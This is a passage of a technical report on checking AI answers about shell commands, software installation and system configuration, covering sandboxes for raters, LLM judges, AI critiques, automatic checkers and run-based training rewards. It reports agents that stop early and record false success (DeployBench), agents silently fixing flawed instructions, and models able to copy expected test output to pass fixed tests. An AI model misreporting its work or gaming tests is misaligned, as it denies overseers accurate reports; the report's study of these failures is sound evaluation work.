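In tests like these, preparing a machine often takes longer than judging the result. A developer can prepare a sandbox once and give every rater a ready-to-use copy. Aids that take less work to provide include search engines, language models, lists of suspected mistakes and recordings of someone else testing the answer. Each aid removes a different part of the work of checking an answer but can add its own errors to the labels.

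### Running both answers side by side

BigCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues described in October 2025, is a public site where people compare code by running it. A comparison works like this:

1. A user writes a request, and two anonymous models answer it with code.
2. The site works out which packages each program needs, installs them and runs each program in its own sandbox.
3. The site shows the answers and results together once both programs have run, so a faster model gains no advantage.
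4. The user can try out the running programs, edit the code and run it again.
5. The user votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad", and then learns which models wrote the answers.

Over five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, leaving out conversations with fewer than two exchanges and those in which no code ran.

In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, people tested the running program for 30 seconds or less, and in only 5.5% did they test it for more than two minutes. These times exclude reading, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7.8 minutes that developers spent on each CodePrefBench pair. Most were shorter than the 72 seconds available to the rater in the earlier pay example. Half a minute is long enough to notice a blank page, but probably not to find a fault that appears only with unusual input.

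Two experienced programmers later relabelled 470 of the comparisons. They had to run all the code, with up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The original voters therefore matched the two programmers about as well as the programmers matched each other, although all of them could have missed the same faults.

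### What a sandbox for configuration would need

BigCodeArena supports eight environments. Five are for web pages and interactive applications (Core Web, React, Vue, Streamlit and Gradio), and the other three are for games (PyGame), diagrams (Mermaid) and ordinary programs (Interpreter). None lets the user configure an operating system or use an administration console.

The site also handles some of the setup that a rater of installation advice would need to test. It installs the packages itself, and its Interpreter environment comes with 101 popular Python packages preinstalled. The models are instructed to put each program in a single file and not to change the files that list a project's dependencies.

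A similar site for procedural answers could start two copies of the same saved machine and put a terminal beside each answer. Raters would no longer have to prepare a machine or repair it afterwards, but they would still have to know what result to look for. To test a nightly backup, they would have to wait for it to run, and to test a sign-in rule, they would need the company's users and devices.

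The main new source of error is a sandbox that differs from the user's machine. For example, many sandboxes are containers that start without systemd, so `systemctl restart ssh` fails in them but works on an ordinary Ubuntu server. A rater might then confidently reject a good answer. A rater might also confidently accept a bad one, since every rater would see both SSH answers succeed on the Ubuntu cloud image.

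### Run results and LLM judges

In a second experiment, called BigCodeReward, Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to judge the comparisons that people had voted on. Each model chose one answer or a tie, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as logs and screenshots. The score is the percentage of choices that matched the human vote.

| LLM judge | Code alone | With run results |
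|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with people more often when given the run results. InternVL3-78B's agreement fell sharply overall, including from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design, but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem solving, where programs mostly print text. This suggests that screenshots caused much of the decline, a problem that would matter less for terminal output. All of these judges are now old, and they received fixed evidence, whereas the judges in a later section choose their own tools.

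The experiment measured agreement with people who had seen the programs run, so the run results gave the judges some of the same evidence. That agreement doesn't show that the votes were right. If voters preferred an attractive page with a broken button, a judge could match them more often by looking at the same page and making the same mistake.

### How to measure what running adds

BigCodeArena's votes can't be used to measure how much running the code improves human labels, because Zhuo and colleagues removed the conversations in which no code ran. Even with those conversations, the comparison could be biased, since people may be more likely to run programs that are easy to test. The randomised experiment suggested earlier, which compares raters who have only the text with raters who also have a prepared machine, would avoid that bias.

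Each pair should contain one working and one broken answer, and the broken one should sometimes look better. Raters with and without a machine should receive the same pay. The researcher should count the labels of raters who had a machine but didn't use it. Excluding those labels would bring back the original problem, because the remaining raters would again have chosen which answers to run. A third group could see the output of a finished test without having a machine. Comparing this group with the others would show whether raters benefit mainly from seeing results or from choosing their own tests.

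The experiment could be fairly small if the benefit is large. A researcher would need about 370 independent labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 0.55 to 0.65 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 0.55 to 0.59, the gain in the earlier example where raters ran one comparison in ten, would take about 2,400 per group. Both numbers would be higher in practice because labels from the same rater, or for the same pair, aren't independent.

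### Search engines and language models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a related comparison with cheaper aids in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Their annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and ask a language model to run code and verify it. They could also consult other models but couldn't leave the decision entirely to one. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

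The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. The researchers then measured how much each set improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
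| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the annotators started, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore reflect the choice of comparisons, but the full protocol's gain is too large to explain that way. The protocol added several tools and rules at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from running code. The benchmarks covered general tasks and had no separate score for configuration.

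A search engine makes it easier to check configuration answers against what is currently true. A rater can look up a package name or find a bug report about the overriding SSH file without preparing a machine. But an outdated page may confirm an outdated answer, as could easily happen with the old menu paths to Conditional Access.

A language model with its own sandbox can also prepare the machine and follow the steps, but it may test the answer on the wrong system. A model without a sandbox can only predict what the commands would do. A rater who doesn't know whether the model ran the commands might mistake a prediction for a test result.

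Raters can also adopt a model's mistakes. To save time, Liu, Zeng and colleagues had models label many answers as correct or incorrect before annotators saw them. The annotators still read the answers but no longer had to query a model about each one. In the earlier maze experiments, people accepted more wrong suggestions when checking took more effort, so a rater judging instructions for a long server set-up may be especially likely to accept the model's label.

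Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If three raters copy their answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for three independent raters of the same accuracy.

This problem also affects one of the study's own checks. On objective questions, annotators without language models matched the study's verified labels 81% of the time, while language models combined with human curation matched them 87% of the time. But annotators had used language models to make the verified labels, so some of the language models' advantage may come from shared mistakes.

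### Written critiques

A language model can also point out possible mistakes and leave the rater to check them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often after seeing a model's critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model that quotes parts of an answer and explains what is wrong with them.

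The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed the code without AI help. They typically had five years of Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

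McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. A sandbox alone may therefore not be enough, because a rater has to suspect a problem before testing for it. A critique can point out a possible problem. For example, a rater told that another file may override the SSH setting can check with `sshd -T` in seconds.

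Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments also wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second contractor preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time.

However, CriticGPT reported invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with it removed some of these but still included more than contractors working alone. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing an invented problem. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best labels.

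They also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique and the answer, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Critiques probably helped people notice real mistakes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some people may also have believed a false criticism.

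Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) state in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the company's earlier reviewing model, CriticGPT, wasn't suitable for practical use. When they gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

They also give a rule for deciding whether a warning is worth showing. Let p be the probability that the warning is right, s the cost that a correct warning saves, k the cost of checking it, and f the damage from a false alarm. The expected benefit is

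p × s - k - (1 - p) × f

Suppose a correct warning saves 20 minutes and a false one wastes 5, not counting the time spent checking it. If the check takes 2 minutes, the warning is worth showing when the probability p that it is correct is above 0.28. If the check takes 15 minutes, p must be above 0.80. A warning about a configuration answer is therefore much more useful if it includes a quick test.

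A critique that lists no errors can also mislead. Trębacz and colleagues warn that programmers may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and a rater might likewise take one as a reason to skip a test.

### Recorded terminal sessions

One person can also run both answers and record the commands and output for every rater to watch. The raters then don't have to prepare a machine, follow the steps or wait for a slow installation. They also don't need special access, because one administrator can record a test of Conditional Access for raters who have no account.

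Sharing a recording can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, three raters who each spend 25 minutes reading and running a pair use 75 minutes in total. If one person makes the recording in 22 minutes, and each rater spends 3 minutes reading and 2 minutes watching, the total is 37 minutes. The saving would be smaller for complicated tasks, since the professionals who reviewed SWE-Cycle logs averaged about one task an hour.

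BigCodeArena records clicks, key presses and scrolling in enough detail to replay them. Zhuo and colleagues used these records to study how people test programs, and suggest using them to train models to test programs the same way. In one example, a user tests an event planner by choosing a date, entering a placeholder name and creating the event. A second rater could watch the replay and learn that the form works, but wouldn't learn what happens if someone enters an invalid date.

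Raters who watch a recording therefore depend on the tests that someone else chose. The person recording may also add a missing `sudo` out of habit, which makes a broken answer appear to work. Some failures may not appear, as in the earlier CUDA example where the command discarded its error messages. Every rater who watches can then make the same mistake.

A developer can reduce these errors by starting each recording on a fresh machine, following the answer exactly and ending with a test of what the user wanted. For the SSH answers, the test would be trying to log in with a password before and after the change. The developer could also save both machines in their final state, so a rater who doubts the recording can run one more command.

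## Automatic checks for commands, installations and configuration

An automatic checker, like a recorded test, depends on a check that someone chose in advance, but it can repeat that check for thousands of answers without a rater. It can accept a broken answer (a false pass) or reject a working one (a false fail).

### Why a checker has to run shell commands

The simplest checker would compare the text of a proposed command with the text of one known to work. Westenfelder and colleagues point out that this can reject correct commands and accept wrong ones, since `awk` and `sed` can do the same job with almost no words in common, and changing a single option can completely alter a command's output.

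Even a program that analyzes what each command does can't always tell whether two commands are equivalent, because Bash is a full programming language. If P is a program that prints nothing and changes no files, then a command that prints "done" is equivalent to one that runs P and then prints "done" exactly when P eventually finishes. A method that could always decide whether two commands are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

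The proof still allows methods that handle most everyday commands. A more practical obstacle is that a command's effect can depend on the state of the machine, which the command's text doesn't describe. `rm *.log` and `rm error.log` do the same thing in a folder whose only log file is `error.log`, but if the folder contains a second log file, `rm *.log` deletes that too.

### Comparing two containers

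Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, run the commands instead. They start two identical Docker containers, which are lightweight isolated Linux systems, and run the reference command in one and the model's commands in the other. The checker then makes these comparisons:

1. It lists the files that were added, changed or deleted in each container and looks for differences between the lists.
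2. For files that changed in both containers, it compares MD5 hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents.
3. It measures how similar the printed outputs are, using a method called TF-IDF that gives more weight to unusual words.

The score combines all three:

score = 0.34 × S + 0.33 × (1 - erf(m)) + 0.33 × c

S is the similarity of the outputs, m is the number of file changes that appear in only one container, and c is the share of files changed in both containers that have matching contents (c is 1 if no files changed in both). The error function, erf, is 0 when m is 0 and quickly approaches 1 as m grows.

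Suppose a model's command prints the right output and edits the right file correctly, but leaves a temporary file behind. Then S, c and m are all 1, and the score is about 0.72. A second stray file lowers it only to 0.67. Yang and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary. They count a task as solved only if the score is exactly 1, so the temporary file makes the answer a failure. Many users wouldn't mind the file, so for them this is a false fail.

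Wrong commands can also pass. InterCode detects file changes with Git, a version-tracking program that records whether a file is executable but not its other permissions. If a user asks to make a document readable only by its owner, a command that also lets a group read it could get a full score, because neither the list of changes nor the hash would differ. A command can also produce the right number by luck. For example, counting every file with "py" in its name gives the same result as counting Python programs if no other file name in the test folder contains those letters.

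InterCode also leaves out much of what administrators do. Yang and colleagues removed commands that use `ssh` or `sudo` and those that need a graphical display.

### When the reference is wrong

A checker that compares answers with a reference needs a correct reference. Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 InterCode pairs by hand and found that 113 were unusable as they stood. Eleven were duplicates, and the other 102 had errors, some more than one. The reference command was wrong in 67 pairs, the request was impossible or too vague in 57, and the container lacked something the command needed, such as a file or a utility, in 32.

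If the reference command is wrong, the checker rejects answers that work and accepts answers that repeat the mistake. Westenfelder and colleagues also found a bug in the script that resets the containers between tasks. The bug let the contents of the two file systems diverge, so even identical commands could give different results.

They repaired 82 of the pairs, removed 20 they could not fix, and wrote new ones. The finished test set has 300 requests, each with two different commands that do what it asks. Creating and verifying the set took more than 100 hours. Even so, a careful person can miss an assumption about the machine. The earlier `find` command, whose result depends on how Linux records access times, comes from the same project's data.

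Some commands damage the test environment. When asked to remove empty folders, one small model added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that many programs rely on, and this corrupted the container. The improved benchmark automatically replaces a broken container, because otherwise one bad answer could make correct answers tested after it fail.

### Deciding whether two outputs mean the same thing

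Two correct commands can print different text. For the request "Print the disk usage of the current directory", Westenfelder and colleagues give the reference command `du -s .`, but a model might answer `du -d 0 -h`. The first might print `2048` and the second `2.0M`, the same amount in a more readable unit. A checker that requires identical output rejects the second command, and so does InterCode's similarity measure. Commands that print the time, describe hardware, number their lines or contact a network cause the same problem.

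Their solution is to run both commands and give a language model the request, the commands and the outputs. They tested this on 600 pairs of commands. In 300 pairs, both commands answered the same request. They made the other 300 by shifting one column of the collection by ten rows, so that each command was paired with an answer to some other request. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall, which are rounded.

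| Checker | Working commands rejected (of 300) | Wrong commands accepted (of 300) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode's output comparison | 105 | 2 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text of the commands only | 285 | 0 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with outputs | 78 | 30 | 82% |
| GPT-4, text of the commands only | 147 | 0 | 76% |
| GPT-4, with outputs | 27 | 3 | 95% |
| Embedding model, text of the commands only | 36 | 50 | 85% |
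| Embedding model, with outputs | 51 | 8 | 90% |

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are in meaning. It costs much less to run than GPT-4, and Westenfelder and colleagues later used the version with outputs to score models.

The outputs helped GPT-4 mainly by reducing how often it rejected working commands, from nearly half with the text alone to fewer than one in ten. All these models are old, and a current one might predict much more from the text, but it would still have to guess what is on the machine.

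The test produced few false passes, but most of its 300 wrong pairs were easy to tell apart, such as a command that reports disk usage and one that renames files. Wrong answers from a good model tend to use the right utility with one wrong option, and the test contained few of those. The 95% would probably be lower on such answers.

A checker that is given the request also has to interpret it. The request to print the disk usage doesn't specify the output format the user needs. `2.0M` is fine for someone who wants to know whether a folder is large, but it would break a script that expects a plain number.

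### What counts as a working installation

An installation rarely has a single output to compare with a reference, so each benchmark defines success as a condition the finished machine must meet, and these conditions vary widely.

*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write a script that prepares a machine for an existing software project. A Python project passes if the script ends with exit code 0, which usually means it finished without an error, and a tool called pyright finds no unresolved imports, which are lines that load a package pyright can't find. Java and Kotlin projects must compile.

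The exit code alone is a very poor test of whether a setup script worked. The best system, which used GPT-4o, wrote scripts that exited cleanly for 310 of 329 Python projects (94%), but only 22 projects (6.7%) also had no unresolved imports, so most of the scripts had run to the end but left something out.

Pyright reads the code without running it, so it accepts a package that is present but crashes when loaded. It would also accept a malicious lookalike that uses the expected import name. It also fails some working setups. Two experienced Python developers wrote scripts for 30 of the projects, and only 20 passed, partly because pyright can't follow imports that a program chooses while running. *PIPer* (2025) likewise traced problems in 3 of 40 EnvBench results to the evaluation itself.

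In *Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a project passes if its container builds and pytest, a common Python test runner, can run its tests, whether or not the tests pass. Hu and colleagues chose this rule because tests may fail due to faults in the project's own code, which aren't the installer's mistake. But the rule would also accept a setup in which every test fails because nobody started the database.

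*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) has 93 tasks, including setting up databases and background services, each with its own success command. Terminal-Bench takes a similar approach to a wider range of command-line work. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, each with written instructions, a container, a set of tests and a known working solution.

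Task-specific tests catch far more, but they still miss any fault that their author didn't think to test for. For example, Arora and colleagues found that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) often made changes that didn't last, such as a setting that applied only to the current terminal session. A check run in that same session would pass, but the setting would be gone when the user opened a new window.

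Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. The newest results in the table predate the latest models, and the two EnvBench figures come from different selections of projects.

| Benchmark | Condition for success | Earlier result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, Python | Exit code 0 and no unresolved imports | 6.7% of 329 (2025) | 44% of 96 (February 2026) |
| Repo2Run | Tests can run | 86.0% of 420 (2025) | 94.0% of 420 (November 2026) |
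| SetupBench, software projects | The task's success command passes | 38.9 to 57.4% (2025) | 90.7% of 54 (November 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The task's tests pass | | 58.3% of a 36-task subset (June 2026) |

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports the Terminal-Bench figure as a starting point, using GPT-5.5 with the benchmark's standard agent. The other newer results come from two versions of the same work. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a machine in stages, saves the machine's state after each one, and returns to an earlier stage when something breaks.

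The November figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. A single attempt succeeded about 73% of the time on SetupBench and 82% on Repo2Run. The three-attempt figures are relevant to someone who builds machines in bulk and can throw away the failures, but the single-attempt rates are more relevant to a user who follows one set of instructions once.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may be weak evidence of skill at routine work.

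### How far a passing check reaches

In an early version of the same work, Li and colleagues used three increasingly hard checks: whether a project installed, whether its tests could run and whether its main program ran. Of 24 C or C++ projects, which are often difficult to install, their agent got 23 to install, 20 to the point where tests could run and 17 to run the main program. A checker that stopped at installation would have accepted six projects that the agent never got running.

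Their definitions require only one successful command for each level, and a command that prints a program's version number can count as a test. Stricter definitions would probably have widened the gap.

For research software, *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds four hardware checks after EnvBench's check for missing imports. The program must then run on a CPU, reach a graphics card, calculate something on one card, and finally use several cards together. A package built for the wrong version of Nvidia's software passes the import check and fails only when the program tries to use the card. The best agent tested passed the final check for 37.5% of the projects that support using several cards.

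DeployBench provides the most direct measurement of what a general check misses. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give an agent a research paper, its code and a bare virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A hidden checker first searches the logs for general signs of failure, such as crashes, missing packages and compilation errors. It then runs a small version of an experiment from the paper and checks for the expected results. Across five models, 181 runs failed. The log search caught 82 of them, and only the experiment revealed the other 99 (54.7%).

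One of those failures involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. The agent installed the project's own library, tried it on a toy model, and recorded a success. The hidden check was to train a real model on 64 examples for three steps, which takes only minutes. It stopped at once because it needed a missing package that the agent's test had not needed.

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success in its notes. The strongest model solved 51.0% of the tasks. It ran a meaningful test before each premature stop, but always tested the wrong thing or too little. A rater who asks a language model to try out an answer could receive the same kind of mistaken success report.

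Li and colleagues' newer agent also writes its own checks, and the gap between the pass rates on its checks and the benchmark's is smaller. On SetupBench, 52 of 54 tasks passed the agent's checks and 49 passed the benchmark's.

### Testing the instructions rather than the machine

Most of these benchmarks score an agent that can read an error message and try something else, whereas a chat answer is fixed text that the user may not know how to repair. Hu and colleagues' agent succeeded on 86.0% of projects, but when the same model read a project's introductory notes and wrote the installation steps in one go, the steps worked for only 22.1%. Current models would do better at both, but the scores in the table above still overstate how often written instructions would succeed unaided.

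A checker that has an agent follow an answer can pass a broken answer, because the agent may fix the answer's mistakes without reporting them. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect by letting their agent repair a machine without copying the repairs into the saved script. The agent completed 66.7% of the tasks on the machine it was working on. When the saved script ran on a fresh machine, only 37.0% of the tasks still passed the agent's own checks, and 25.9% passed the benchmark's.

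An automatic checker therefore needs the same fresh machine and exact steps as a recorded test. HerAgent and the system in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) both end with a clean run of this kind, but they start from scripts. A chat answer mixes commands with sentences such as "replace the example address with your own", and a person or program has to turn these into actions without improving them.

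### Configuration: from valid syntax to observed behaviour

For a changed setting, a checker can look at several levels, each of which can pass while the next one fails.

1. **Syntax.** The file follows the rules of its format. `nginx -t` checks this for the web server nginx, as `sshd -t` does for SSH.
2. **Settings in effect.** The program has adopted the intended value, after combining all its files and defaults.
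3. **Behaviour.** The system does what the user wanted when someone tries it.

The two SSH answers differ at the second level, where another file overrides the first one. A program may also still be using settings it read earlier. In the PostgreSQL database, for example, an administrator can raise the connection limit in the configuration file and reload the settings, but this limit changes only after a full restart. Until then, `SHOW max_connections` still prints the old number, even though the file is valid and contains the new one.

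Some failures in Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, appear only at the third level. A file can define a "service", which passes incoming requests to the copies of an application that carry a certain label. If the label in the file is `web-app` and the application's label is `webapp`, the file is valid and Kubernetes accepts it, but requests fail because no application matches the service's label. A checker with access to a Kubernetes cluster can detect the problem in seconds by sending a request.

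CloudEval-YAML, a 2023 benchmark for this type of file, uses handwritten tests for each problem. Comparing a file with a reference would take less work, but it has the same weakness as comparing shell commands, because two files can differ in names and layout and still do the same job.

With Terraform, a user describes cloud servers, networks and storage in files, and the program creates them. `terraform validate` checks that the files are consistent without contacting the cloud provider. `terraform plan` lists what the program would create, change or delete. Neither command creates anything, so some errors appear only when the user applies the plan. For example, the names of storage areas on Amazon's cloud have to be unique across customers, but a plan can show no errors even when another customer already has the name.

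IaC-Eval, published in 2024, has 458 Terraform problems for Amazon's cloud. Its checker produces a plan and tests the planned resources against rules that encode the user's request. GPT-4, the best model at the time, solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 86.6% on a collection of short Python exercises. That model is long out of date, and the 19.4% figure doesn't separate files that produce no plan from files that plan the wrong thing. Checking only the plan avoids the cost of renting real servers, but it accepts files that use a resource name that is already taken.

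Routers are harder to test directly, because a mistake can cut off the network and few people have a spare to test on. Batfish, an open-source tool, reads the configuration files of all the routers in a network and calculates which routes they would use. An engineer can then check, without touching any equipment, whether one machine could reach another.

Batfish reads the configuration files of several routers together, so it can catch errors that don't show up in any single file. For example, when two neighbouring routers exchange routes, each one's file must contain the other's network number. If one file has the wrong number, both files can be valid on their own, but the routers won't connect. Batfish relies on a model of how each manufacturer's routers behave, so it can't detect a fault in a router's own software or a loose cable.

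### Settings changed through menus

When an answer consists of menu steps, a checker can ignore the screen and read the setting that the menu controls. In AndroidWorld, a 2024 benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, one program puts the device into a known state before each task, and another reads the device's stored settings, files or databases afterwards. For example, if the task is to turn on Bluetooth, the command `settings get global bluetooth_on` prints 1 if Bluetooth is on.

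OSWorld, also from 2024, does the same for desktop computers. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a saved virtual machine, and a script written for the task collects the evidence at the end. A browser keeps many of its privacy settings in a file, so the script can read that file instead of looking for a ticked box in a screenshot.

A check needs a known starting state as much as a final reading. If Bluetooth was already on, an answer that did nothing would pass. The same would happen with a check of password login on the Ubuntu cloud image.

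However, the final state doesn't show how the device got there. AndroidWorld and OSWorld test agents, which may reach the right setting by any route, while a rater is judging whether written steps such as "open Settings, then Connections" lead to it. If an agent follows an outdated path, finds that the menu has moved and locates the setting anyway, the state check passes even though the instructions were wrong. To catch this error, the checker would have to stop at the first step that doesn't match the screen, but it might then reject instructions that call a button "Networks" when the label is "Network".

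Developers can save, duplicate and restore the software on an Android phone or a desktop computer, but a cloud console such as Microsoft's Entra admin center runs on the vendor's machines. Developers can't keep an old version of the console for comparison or restore it after each answer. When the vendor moves a menu, they have to revise every stored test that uses it.

A script can often still read the stored settings. Microsoft, for example, offers a programming interface that returns an organisation's Conditional Access rules as data, so a script could confirm that a rule exists and applies to the intended group. But whether the rule has the right effect depends on the company's own users and devices, which a test organisation lacks. Answers tested in the same organisation can also interfere with each other, and a badly written sign-in rule can lock out the administrator account needed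 to undo it.

### What the environments cost

The benchmarks with stricter checks are smaller. EnvBench, which never runs the software it installs, covers 994 projects, and Repo2Run covers 420. SetupBench has 93 tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89, and DeployBench has 51, while ResearchEnvBench has 44 projects. Eliseeva and colleagues chose EnvBench's light checks partly to include more projects. DeployBench reports that writing a reference installation and a checker by hand for each task limited its size.

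Few projects publish the hours they spent. Westenfelder and colleagues spent at least 100 hours on 300 requests for one-line commands, or at least 20 minutes per request. CloudEval-YAML took more than 1,200 hours for 1,011 problems, or a little over an hour each, but the 1,011 include reworded versions of the same problems.

Language models have made setup attempts cheap enough that a developer can afford to discard many failures. Li and colleagues' agent spent an average of $0.30 and 21 minutes on each SetupBench task with GPT-5.4. With the older GPT-4.1, it cost $0.12 per task, compared with $2.20 for a general-purpose coding agent using the same model. The system in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) attempted 154 projects in 76 minutes, about half a minute each, though such attempts produced a correct environment for only 20 to 30% of projects.

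Deciding what success looks like and confirming that the check detects it still take considerable effort. A model can draft the check, but it can easily test less than the task requires, as DeployBench's agents did. Running the check also takes time and hardware. DeployBench allows an agent 10 to 60 minutes per task on a fresh machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and 22 of its tasks need a graphics card.

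Whether a checker is worth building depends on how often the developer will use it. If an engineer who earns $40 an hour needs three hours to prepare a server and a reliable test for one configuration request, the checker costs $120, leaving aside the cost of the machines. Paying a rater to run both answers by hand cost about $16.67 per comparison in the earlier example, so the checker is cheaper if it is used for at least eight comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a model may answer the same request hundreds of times, but a question that one user asked once about a company's mail server will probably never need eight comparisons.

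## Training on run results, and how automatic checks go wrong

An expensive checker is most worthwhile in training, where a model may answer the same request hundreds of times. A developer can turn each run result into a reward or use it to label one answer as better than another. Either way, when the checker gets a result wrong, the model is trained on that error.

### Rewards and preference pairs

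The direct method is to reward a model when its answer passes a check. CodeRL (2022) did this with unit tests, which check whether a piece of code gives the expected output. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let the model see some test results and try again. Later projects moved from puzzles to real software. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2025) supplied 2,438 tasks from Python projects, each with a working environment and tests. NVIDIA's training of Nemotron 3 Ultra also covers command-line work.

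In RLEF, the model wrote a program for a competition problem, saw how it did on a few public tests, and had up to three attempts. The reward also depended on private tests that the model never saw:

- 1 if the final program passed every test
- -1 if it failed any test
- -0.2 for a response without valid code

The researchers also subtracted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training raised the share of test problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved within three attempts from 27.5% to 40.1%. The researchers used private tests because a model that is shown the expected output of a fixed test can copy it into its next program without solving the problem.

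The indirect method pairs a passing answer with a failing answer to the same request and labels the passing one as better. A reward model can learn from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, just as it learns from human labels, and then score new answers without running them. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from about 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, then trained two models with different rewards and compared their average scores on four sets of programming problems.

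| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Test results | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

A reward model can do better than the tests it learned from, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer scores. If all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, a pass-or-fail reward doesn't show which came closest.

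The method still depends on good tests. When the researchers built the pairs from a collection with machine-written tests, training with the resulting reward model produced a weaker coding model, which scored 11.6 instead of 16.0 on the hardest problem set. When they counted programs that passed more than 70% of their tests as good answers, the average score fell from 38.6 to 37.9.

A developer could try the same approach with configuration answers by running several thousand on prepared machines, training a reward model on the results, and using that model to score answers to chat requests that come without a machine. CodeScaler's problems called for self-contained programs, so its results don't show how well this would work when an answer's success depends on the user's server.

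### Predicting whether an installation will work

Running answers during training is harder when the answers are installation scripts, because each script needs its own container. *PIPer* mentions a recent training run that used up to 512 containers at once. The JetBrains researchers who developed PIPer avoided this by having an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, predict what each script would do.

They used the projects from EnvBench and its two measures, a script's exit code and the unresolved imports it leaves. If n is the number of unresolved imports that the judge predicts, the reward is

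- -1 if the answer contains no script
- 0 if the judge predicts an exit code other than 0
- max(1 - n/100, 0) otherwise

A script with five predicted unresolved imports therefore earns 0.95, although EnvBench would count it as a failure. The formula rewards partial progress but gives the model little incentive to fix the last few imports.

The judge received guidelines based on a study of scripts that GPT-4o had written for 40 projects. Only 2 of the scripts worked, while 16 stopped with an error and 22 left imports unresolved. The researchers identified 11 kinds of mistake in the scripts and 3 kinds of problem in the projects themselves. These were the most common:

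| Problem | Projects (of 40) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The project's code uses packages that its configuration files don't list | 10 | Unresolved imports |
| The script leaves out an optional group of packages, such as those for testing | 9 | Unresolved imports |
| The script has a syntax error | 4 | Script stops |
| The packages need conflicting versions of one another | 3 | Script stops |
| A command conflicts with what is already on the machine | 3 | Script stops |
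| The script installs the project in a way that doesn't suit development | 3 | Unresolved imports |

One script also tried to install a package that doesn't exist on PyPI. A judge can find a syntax error by reading the script, but unlisted packages, the most common problem, don't appear in it. The researchers tried giving the judge more information about each project, and tried an agent that could explore the project's files. Neither noticeably improved the trained model.

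The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 2,500 scripts by a larger model, all of which had finished with exit code 0 when run. They then used reinforcement learning with the predicted rewards. They also tested each stage alone.

| Model | EnvBench, average successes per run (of 329) | Repo2Run, solved within five attempts (of 420) | Terminal-Bench, solved within ten attempts (of 80) |
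|---|---|---|---|
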